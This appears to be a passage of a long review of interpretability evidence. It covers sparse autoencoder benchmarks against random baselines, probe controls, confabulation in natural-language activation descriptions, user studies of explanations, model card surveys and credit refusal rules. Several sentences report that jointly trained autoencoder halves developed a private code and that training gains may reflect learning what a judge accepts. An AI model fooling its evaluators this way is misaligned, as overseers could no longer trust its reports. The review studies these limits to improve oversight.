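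Real concepts vary widely in frequency. In a second version of the test, the most common concepts were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about three in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Poor recovery of rare concepts would be expected, because they contribute very little to the average error that training minimizes. This makes the designs less useful to auditors, who may be looking for something rare.

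The exact percentages may not carry over to language models. The artificial data had 20 active concepts in 100 dimensions, which is more crowded than the 160 active entries in 2,304 dimensions that the researchers mostly used on a real model. The artificial concepts also occurred independently, but TopK again came closest to the true directions on a separate benchmark with correlated concepts.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

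Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders with 73,728 entries on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The entries' directions are random and never change. Training only adjusts when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder.** Each entry responds to a random pattern. Training only adjusts its threshold and its direction.
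- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Training adjusts everything, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The researchers used three scores besides explained variance. For interpretability, one language model labelled an entry from the passages that activated it most, and another used the label to predict which of 100 new passages activated the entry. For probing, a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from the single most relevant entry. Guessing scores 0.5 in both tests. For causal editing, the researchers copied the values of selected entries from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

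The trained BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.90 on interpretability, 0.72 on probing and 0.72 on editing. The best baseline scores were 0.87, 0.69 and 0.73, respectively, but none of the three baselines achieved all of them.

| BatchTopK dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
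| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder, which came closest overall, is also the least random, because its directions can still learn a good deal. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any concept, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. However, raising the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the similarity a direction can reach with most concepts to about 0.3, only lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

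An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 on editing, because it would fail to change the target fact but preserve all the others. One baseline trained on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, but still scored 0.49 on editing, against 0.53 for the fully trained dictionary. Editing therefore barely worked for either. On Gemma, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is also little better than no edit, while the soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 is well above that level and matches the trained dictionary.

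"Match" overstates the results as a whole. In 30 comparisons covering two models, trained dictionaries were significantly better on explained variance every time, on probing 21 times and on editing 20 times. With three training runs per variant, the remaining comparisons can't establish equal performance.

Still, the gaps are far smaller than one would expect if these scores measured whether a dictionary had found the model's own concepts. A dictionary with 73,728 entries will contain some that match news topics or programming languages by chance. The interpretability test is also easy, because its negative examples are random passages, so any entry with a recognisable theme will score well. If a model card reports an interpretability score of 0.90, readers need the score of a partly random dictionary for comparison.

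### Training the same dictionary twice

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds shared only about 30% of their dictionary entries. The overlap should be much higher if a dictionary lists the model's own concepts.

More training data improves sparse autoencoder dictionaries, but slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million activations with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million. They paired the entries of each dictionary with those of its reference twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

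| Design and training activations | Same partner in both pairings | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK, 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK, 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU, 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU, 50 million | 85% | 47% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference after only 5 million activations, and interpretability scores were sometimes higher with less data, so a developer could not tell from either measure that most entries had yet to stabilize. Having the same partner in both pairings also does not reliably show that two entries represent the same concept. In one such pair, the smaller dictionary's entry was labeled as medical topics, particularly cancer, and its partner was labeled as mathematical expressions and code.

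These overlaps may overstate how much separate training runs agree. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the entry has the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of entries, that would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random directions. If they did, runs with different starting points would probably agree less.

The instability can be read more charitably. Gerasimov and co-authors, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the unstable entries individually carry little information and cluster in small subspaces that do reappear from run to run. Two dictionaries could describe the same plane using different axes, much as rotated neurons can carry the same two concepts. In that case, the stable finding is the plane, not the label on any one axis.

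### How reliable the scores are

Most of these scores come from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. In May 2026, Chanin audited six of its quality measures.

He first evaluated one fixed autoencoder five times with different random seeds, so that any variation came from the test. For probing with a single entry, two scores from single runs have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference can be distinguished from that variation. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in the random-baseline study is smaller than that. For interpretability the threshold is 0.016, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.87 is probably real.

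Two of the measures failed outright. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data (in which all the doctors are men, for example) and measures how much switching off the entries linked to gender reduces the bias. The other, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether switching off the entries for one profession harms the classifier for that profession and spares the rest. In the versions that switch off 500 entries, both scores fell during training, which would make an untrained dictionary better than a trained one. On artificial data, Chanin also built a perfect dictionary from the true concepts, but the standard version of spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of 35 trained ones.

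Probing did better, and its scores were generally higher for dictionaries closer to the true concepts. But the scores hit a ceiling when the classifier could use 16 entries. Nearly every trained dictionary then scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A variant of the test that used 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable measure in the audit.

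This check could not cover the interpretability and editing scores, because computing them requires real text and a real language model. These scores are also the most relevant to a published dictionary of labelled concepts, and nobody has validated them against known concepts.

Comparing similar designs is harder still. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On single-entry probing, a different variant scored best in each round of training. A developer who picks an autoencoder because it came first on one run of SAEBench may therefore be choosing a favorable random seed rather than a better design.

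### Comparisons with simpler methods

A developer who already knows which concept to look for can find it with simpler methods. Chanin cites a comparison by Kantamneni and co-authors in which classifiers that used dictionary entries did worse than plain logistic regression. This held when data were scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. Google DeepMind reported similarly disappointing results on a safety-related probing task.

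AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and co-authors, compares ways of steering a model's output towards a concept. Steering with dictionary entries did worse than asking for the concept in a prompt. It also did worse than adding a direction computed as the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

These comparisons measure usefulness, and they give the simpler methods an advantage because a probe or a difference of averages starts from labelled examples of the concept, while the autoencoder had to learn it without labels. Prompting involves no claim about the model's internals, so its better result is no evidence that the dictionary's entries are meaningless. But a developer who wants to monitor a model for one known concept has little reason to use a dictionary.

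### Why probes need controls too

A probe's accuracy can be as misleading as an autoencoder's. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 activations per word at each layer. A linear classifier with that many inputs can almost always fit 2,000 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe's accuracy is therefore informative only on examples that weren't used to train it.

Testing a probe on new sentences doesn't rule out memorisation, because most of the words in them may also have occurred in training. If a probe tells nouns from verbs with 95% accuracy on new sentences, it may have memorised which words are nouns. One can check by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and training the same kind of probe on these labels. If that probe reaches 90% on the new sentences, the activations identify words very well, and the 95% is weak evidence that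 the activations represent grammar.

Training the probe on a network with random weights shows how much it can read when the network has learned nothing. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the text alone shows whether the activations add anything to what a reader could see. Probes for rare concepts need balanced data, because a probe for something present in 1% of passages can reach 99% accuracy by always answering "absent". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports this problem with a classifier for 512 mostly rare words, which achieved a low training loss without making any of the words readable.

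Probes can also stop working when a model is trained further. Dingeto continued to train models after fitting probes to them, and the probes' performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. The activations still contained the information, and a linear map between the old and new activations restored the probes' performance without new labels. A probe result in a model card therefore applies to one version of the model, and the developer has to recheck it after every update.

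### What dictionaries are still good for

Unlike a probe, a dictionary offers tens of thousands of candidate concepts that nobody had to name in advance. The random baselines do little to weaken the case for using dictionaries to find candidates, because a candidate is useful whatever its source, as long as the developer tests it by some other means before publishing it.

A poor average score does not refute a good experiment on one entry. The "Golden Gate Bridge" intervention still confirms that one direction affects the output as its label implies. But an intervention can't show that the entry is one of the model's own units, since edits with the soft-frozen dictionary also succeeded.

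Newer designs improve some scores. The identifiable autoencoder of Nelson and colleagues, which also allows negative strengths, had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and gave more consistent results between runs. However, TopK's own results are a reason for caution. It was by far the best design on artificial data, but when Korznikov and colleagues trained it on Gemma, its partly random versions were competitive with the full one, as with the other designs. They describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods and not a verdict on autoencoders, and recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design.

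### Descriptions in words

A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into text and then tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Its description runs to several paragraphs, while a dictionary label is a short phrase, so the description can contain many more errors. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for openly available models. One language model split each description into separate claims and checked them against the original model's input text. Another was given only the description and had to answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, or pick its true continuation from ten candidates.

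| Model described | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 79% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 85% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 86% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 83% | 99% |

So most of the claims lack support, yet the descriptions are informative. For example, one text gave the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. The description correctly conveyed that someone's real name was coming, but it offered three different invented names.

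These percentages only approximate how often a description states something that the activation doesn't contain, because the descriptions were checked against the text. An activation can also hold a guess about what comes next or an inference about the writer, and a description that reported either would count as unsupported. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a "substantial rate" of false claims that stayed roughly flat during training, but the rate rose when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models.

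Dingeto came closer to testing the activation itself. He took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions of Qwen 2.5 7B's activations, replaced each with a false alternative, and measured whether the activation rebuilt from the description got worse. Only about 2% of the changes made a clear difference, although the descriptions as a whole scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Paraphrasing a description barely affected its score, while masking its content words ruined it. The reconstruction therefore depends on the description's gist, and a good score is not evidence that any particular name or number in it is correct.

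The 2% is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Probes also recovered little of the detail. Their accuracy above chance was about 6% for specific facts and 18% for the gist. This suggests that much of the detail was missing from the activation, or at least wasn't in a form that a linear probe could read.

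In small models trained on artificial stories, where the content of every activation was known, the descriptions gave a value for every detail, even those the model had not yet read. For those unread details, they were right no more often than chance. In all five runs, the two halves of the autoencoder also developed a private code while training together, so that false wording helped the reconstructor. The same wording gave little help to a reconstructor trained separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of such codes in their much larger models, since translating a description into French or shuffling its points hardly affected reconstruction.

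Descriptions also leave things out. In one of Dingeto's artificial settings, probes could read certain details 55–72% of the time, but the descriptions stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. A description that does not mention deception is therefore weak evidence that the activation contains no trace of it.

### Whose knowledge a description contains

A description of a model's activations can be true and still reveal nothing about the model, because much of the input text is recoverable from activations and a tool can reconstruct the text and describe that instead. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason why activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, are hard to evaluate. Their changes to training made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. *Do Activation Verbalization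 Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) adds that descriptions often reflect world knowledge stored in the describing model more than knowledge stored in the model under study.

Bazzani and Mossing designed tests that are harder to pass this way. In one, Qwen3-8B had to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a piece of prose, or the native language of someone writing in English. With nearly every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This is good evidence that the descriptions bring out information the model doesn't state when asked. It is less certain that the model had already inferred the answer, because the verbaliser is a separately trained copy and may have inferred it from cues in the activation.

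In another test, Qwen answered a series of multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, until the last question, where it marked a wrong one. When Qwen got that question wrong, the researchers removed the mark and asked again to find out whether it had caused the error. A judge then tried to work this out from the description. Neither longer training nor the improved versions of the tool clearly improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing also cite work by Karvonen and co-authors, in which several activation tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. A developer who wants to state in a model card that a hint caused an answer should remove the hint and run the model again.

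The best argument for these tools is that they produce leads people can check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it represented the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. These faulty records are solid evidence whether or not the descriptions were accurate in every detail.

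### Attempts to reduce false claims

Bazzani and Mossing found that penalising false claims throughout training mostly made the descriptions vaguer. Adding the penalty only for a short final phase made the claims substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere. However, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims both during training and in the final test, so part of the gain may come from learning what that judge accepts.

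A tool could also report its confidence in an answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating this confidence, using models that had learned a secret word in fine-tuning but never wrote it. Listing the possible words and having the oracle score each one gave the highest accuracy and best separated right answers from wrong ones, but this method works only if the auditor can list the possible answers beforehand.

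As a remedy, Dingeto changed the model instead of the tool, training a 160-million-parameter language model together with small classifiers that keep chosen content readable in its activations. A separate probe could then check a description's claims about that content. The probe scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% when the model was trained without the classifiers. The check covers only content that the developer chose before training, and it has not yet been tried on a large model.

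## Experiments with people who use explanations

A faithful explanation may not help the person reading it. A loan officer who sees the bank's attribution scores might get better at predicting the model's score for the next applicant, or at noticing when a score is wrong. An auditor might discover that the model relies on age. Either of them might also trust the model more, whether or not it is reliable. Researchers have measured all four outcomes and often find a gain in one without a gain in the others.

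### Predicting what the model will do

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a linear regression, so its coefficients explained it completely. Some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the predictions. The model had two versions, one with two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) and one with eight, whose rounded predictions matched for nearly every apartment in the test.

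Participants guessed each prediction before seeing it. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two coefficients guessed best. Those who saw all eight guessed worst, behind even those who saw none. A perfectly faithful explanation can therefore be worse than none if it gives people too much to take in.

Attribution scores have since produced better results on this kind of task. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 335 online participants use five features to predict a model's decisions about wine quality, forest type or income. One group never saw explanations. The others saw either signed attribution scores from SHAP or LIME, or a simpler version without the negative scores. In each of two sessions, participants practised on ten cases and then predicted the model's decisions on 36 more, half of them without explanations.

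Participants who could see the signed scores did significantly better than the group that had never seen any. This advantage is partly a result of the task. Participants mostly added up the bars for each side and chose the larger total, which comes close to reading off the answer because SHAP scores add up to the model's output (relative to a baseline). The cases without explanations are a better test of learning. In those cases, people who had practised with explanations still generally did better than those who had not, although the pattern varied between datasets.

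In both of these studies, the explanations were about as accurate as the method allowed. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied the accuracy. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether a certain stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the stretch that had supposedly determined the class. In three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that only part of it covered the correct stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants classified 20 more and described the pattern they thought the AI used.

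| Share of heatmap in the right place | Predictions correct | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so a heatmap that was 70% right was almost useless. The results were too uncertain to show whether 100% was better than 85%. Even with perfect heatmaps, some participants predicted very well while others stayed near chance, and some of the good predictors described the wrong pattern. The heatmap percentages measure overlap with a known region, so they aren't directly comparable to the fidelity scores that a developer might compute for a real model. Still, the results suggest that publishing a mediocre explanation because it is "mostly right" may be no better than publishing a random one.

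A language model can also explain its answers in its own words. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question before and after reading such an explanation. Their written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it gave a rule that the model also applied to the follow-up. Explanations that were persuasive but had no bearing on the follow-up answer could distract participants.

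### Catching the model's mistakes

Being able to predict a model does not make people better at noticing its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Their model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. Participants who could see the coefficients had the information they needed to spot the problem, yet they stayed closer to the bad estimate than those who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

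This was probably because the coefficients drew participants' attention away from the apartment itself. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they were introduced to the model, and those who saw the coefficients then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, showing the coefficients did essentially no harm when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. A warning about unusual inputs may therefore help people catch errors more than a fuller explanation would.

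Some recent experiments found modest benefits. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance, defined as following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Adding plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined its evidence into one recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. Splitting up the advice made people less willing to override it when it was wrong, but adding explanations did not measurably do so. An improvement of two to four decisions in a hundred could matter in a busy loan office, though few individual users would notice it.

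*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain nothing useful, with explanations that people could act on. The actionable ones significantly improved users' scores on the task. However, at least one comparison between actionable explanations and no explanation was not statistically significant, so their benefit over no explanation is less certain than their benefit over placebos.

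### Finding a fault in the training

Developers often recommend explanation tools for finding problems in a model or its data. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. The researchers gave each participant a model that predicted income from census records, along with either SHAP or a tool that plotted the parts of a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. They prepared six problems, most of them planted in the data, and asked a question about each one.

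Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. For instance, the researchers had changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed. One who saw the spike concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category.

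These numbers show only that data scientists can see a fault in a plot and still find reasons to dismiss it. Everyone in the study used a tool, so there was no baseline for judging whether the plots helped or hurt.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) did include a group without explanations. The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some of the classifiers were sound, and others relied on a shortcut the researchers had planted in the training images. Participants saw saliency maps from SmoothGrad, concept scores from TCAV, the training images with the highest influence scores, or only the model's predictions. The researchers warned some participants that there might be a shortcut. The table gives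 the median rating, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants rejected the faulty model only when they had both TCAV scores and a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know what to look for. That is fair if "works" means getting people to reject a bad model. But among participants who weren't warned, those given SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while those without explanations rated both the same. A one-point difference is weak evidence, though, because participants who were warned but had no explanations rated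 the faulty model a point higher than the sound one.

TCAV succeeded, but it can test only for shortcuts that someone has already thought of. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods can detect shortcuts nobody suspected, but its evidence comes from measuring the explanations, not from testing them with people.

### Training examples and internal concepts in people's hands

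The influential training images in Adebayo and colleagues' study led to a rating of 3 for every model, with or without a warning, so they did not help people tell good models from bad. One reason may be that these images reveal a shortcut only if the person starts from an input that contains it. Someone who checks an ordinary photograph of a dog will mostly see other ordinary photographs of dogs.

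Training examples can still be a useful comparison for other explanations. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study by Nguyen and co-authors in which feature attributions were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. But similar images are not necessarily influential, so a study in which similar images help people is no evidence that influence scores would help too.

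The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on examples or rules were often persuasive and made people rely more on predictions, including wrong ones. For example, a loan officer who sees three past borrowers who resembled the applicant and defaulted may find it hard to argue with the model's refusal, even if the model refused for another reason.

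There is less evidence on dictionaries of internal concepts. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) introduces a tool that ranks the entries of a sparse autoencoder by how they relate to a classifier's mistakes. For example, it can list the entries most often active on technology articles that the classifier wrongly labels as business. Five doctoral students who already knew about sparse autoencoders used the tool for 30 minutes to explore a news article classifier through a dictionary of 6,144 entries.

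Participants found the rankings helpful, and some found entries with high error rates. But the tool showed only a few words around each activation, so they could not tell whether the model had misread the article or a person had mislabelled it. Some entries had no clear meaning, and some did not respond as expected when participants typed in their own test sentences. The study had no comparison group and no planted fault, so it provides feedback on the tool's design but does not show that the concepts helped anyone find a problem.

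### Trust that the evidence does not support

Kaur and colleagues followed their observations with a survey of 197 people who worked with machine learning. About half saw real plots, and the others saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the altered plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable and rated the model just as ready for use. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

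Many participants trusted the tools for reasons unrelated to what the plots showed. In the earlier observations, one data scientist admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values but accepted them because the tool was popular. Few people in the survey could accurately describe what the plots showed. Those who used the additive model read its plots more accurately and with less effort than those who used SHAP. However, the two tools explained different models and drew different plots, so the method itself may not have caused the difference.

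Experience does not clearly help people read explanations better. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to explore records of the Titanic's passengers. Novices tended to let the plots guide their whole analysis and risked relying on them too much. Experts started from their own hypotheses and used the plots selectively. Afterwards, both groups answered ten questions about the data and model. Novices averaged 80.9% and experts 74.2%, but the gap is less than one question and about the size of its standard error, so it is not evidence that novices read the plots better. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7.

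Asking users whether an explanation helped them is therefore a poor test. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted the AI only when the heatmaps were fully correct. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, actionable explanations, placebo explanations and no explanation would have seemed equally good from a survey alone. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, explanations improved decisions in some settings and encouraged uncritical agreement in others.

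### What people understood from a model card

The people in these experiments knew what the model was for, but readers of a model card may not. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 10 experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics, then 20 analysts who used models at work but had no formal training in the field. The analysts read a real card from Hugging Face for a sentiment model, which labels a sentence as positive or negative.

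Almost half of the analysts could not correctly say what the model did. Four thought it was a general text classifier and could not say what it would output. Others confused it with the more general language model it was built on, or mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly were unsure. All ten experts had expected non-experts to struggle, but the researchers were surprised by how much they struggled.

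The analysts wanted a plain statement of the model's purpose at the top, less jargon, and worked examples. One said they would lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds of searching. The interactive card that Crisan and colleagues built gave them a short summary with the technical details folded away, definitions of metrics, and warnings when a subgroup was too small for a reliable score. It also let them type in their own sentences and see the model's answer. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work, though four felt overloaded.

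Part of this improvement may come from the order of the interview, since every analyst had already spent time with the standard card before seeing a demonstration of the interactive one for the same model. Many of the features they liked, such as the summary and the warnings, would also work on an ordinary page. The sections on ethics and unintended uses were hard to act on in both formats, and two analysts worried that more guidance there would create a false sense of security.

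### How far the results carry over

Most participants in the larger experiments were online workers doing a short task for a fixed fee. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of concept explanations in which people learned about an image classifier from three sets of five pictures. The session took five to eight minutes and paid $1.40. A compliance officer deciding whether to buy a credit model has more time, more at stake and more knowledge of lending, and so might notice a strange score that an online worker would miss.

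Other features of these experiments probably make explanations look more useful than they would be in a published document such as a model card, whose readers are not screened or trained. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension check, about a third of those who took it. They also gave participants practice with feedback, as did Baer and colleagues.

Recruiting more realistic participants is also getting harder. Naqvi and colleagues first advertised on public forums and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. Interviews revealed that most of these recruits knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded that round and recruited through universities, professional groups and personal contacts. Of the 290 people who responded, 108 qualified and 23 completed the study,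 all aged between 21 and 30. The researchers stopped there because they judged that the interviews were no longer producing new findings.

None of these studies tested what a buyer or regulator learns from an explanation printed in a model card. The experiments on explanations also gave people a tool or a task, and the model card that Crisan and colleagues gave people had no attribution scores, influential examples or internal concepts.

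## What published model documents contain

Most published model cards, like the one Crisan and colleagues tested on analysts, do not explain the model's predictions. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) graded 100 cards from Hugging Face on eleven topics and found that about 20% covered interpretability. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation, and about 60% listed uses to avoid.

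### What the counts cover

Mamirov and colleagues graded each topic as detailed, mentioned only or absent. A topic counted as detailed if the document gave specifics, such as metrics or information a reader could act on. A chart of SHAP values could therefore count as detailed even if it did not state the baseline or value function, which readers need in order to tell what the values measure.

They also built a scorecard for documentation, which gives 25% of the marks to safety evaluation and 20% to critical risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Interpretability is not scored separately, so a developer could get full marks without explaining any predictions. When they reviewed documents for five leading models of late 2025, they highlighted interpretability studies only in Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5.

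The largest count is older and did not cover interpretability. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues searched the 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022 for keywords that mark each standard section.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
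| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only 15% of these cards had an evaluation section, while over 90% of the later sample reported evaluation metrics. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of cards. Popular models have fuller cards, as the right-hand column shows, and Mamirov and colleagues picked their 100 cards to cover a range of model types and sizes rather than at random. The methods also differ, and a keyword search can miss a results table under an unusual heading. The 100 cards used 947 different section names, 97 of them for information about usage.

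The 20% figure for interpretability is therefore probably too high for Hugging Face as a whole. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found more than 2.6 million public models there in February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were at least six months old and larger than 300 megabytes, only 66,909 had at least two likes. Few people have reason to document the rest carefully, and in 2022 more than half of all models had no model card.

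Counting filled sections also doesn't distinguish text that developers wrote from text that software inserted. Of the 639 environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 matched the text that two model-building tools insert automatically. Those entries may still be accurate, since the same software trains the model and can track its emissions. Automatically generated explanations are riskier, because a developer who accepts a library's defaults may not know which baseline and value function produced the scores.

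For *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej drew up 43 requirements from guidelines on ethical AI and existing documentation frameworks, then checked ten model cards against them. They found that developers concentrate on capability and reliability and overlook explainability. The sample is small, but five cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised and the other five from models then trending on Hugging Face, so a typical card would probably have done worse.

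Developers have some reason to write detailed model cards. A Hugging Face employee wrote them for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each, and Liang and colleagues report that downloads rose moderately compared with similar models. Whether explaining a model's predictions adds to this effect is unknown. Wu and colleagues found that popular models have longer cards with more code examples and links, but the 31 features they measured did not include whether a card contains such an explanation.

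*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores large developers out of 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, perhaps partly because the index added new indicators and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index also reports that companies tend to publish the results of capability and risk tests, but too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the results. Readers need the same details to judge an attribution score, but a model card that gives the score without them would still be counted as including an explanation.

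### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, loan refusal letters can give applicants something close to feature attribution. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to notify refused applicants, normally within 30 days of a completed application, and either give the principal reasons or explain how to request them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot just write that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score".

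Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation, lenders who use scoring systems may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The Bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. Lenders need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so they can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence".

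The interpretation also describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, taken either over applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark or over all applicants. The choice of average can change which reasons are selected, as this invented scorecard with a pass mark of 50 shows.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
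|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Debts | 15 | 30 | 28 |
| Length of credit history | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 30 | 53 | 70 |

The applicant falls furthest short on debts (by 15 points) when compared with people who barely passed, and on payment history (by 20 points) when compared with everyone. A lender may use either baseline. On a scorecard with 30 factors, the two baselines could lead to letters with entirely different reasons.

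Both methods assume a scorecard on which each factor earns its own points. In the toy loan model, a missed payment lowers the score by an amount that depends on the applicant's debts. A lender with such a model has to divide the drop in score among the factors by some other method, such as Shapley values. The interpretation permits other methods if their results are substantially similar, but it was written with scorecards in mind and does not define similarity for a neural network.

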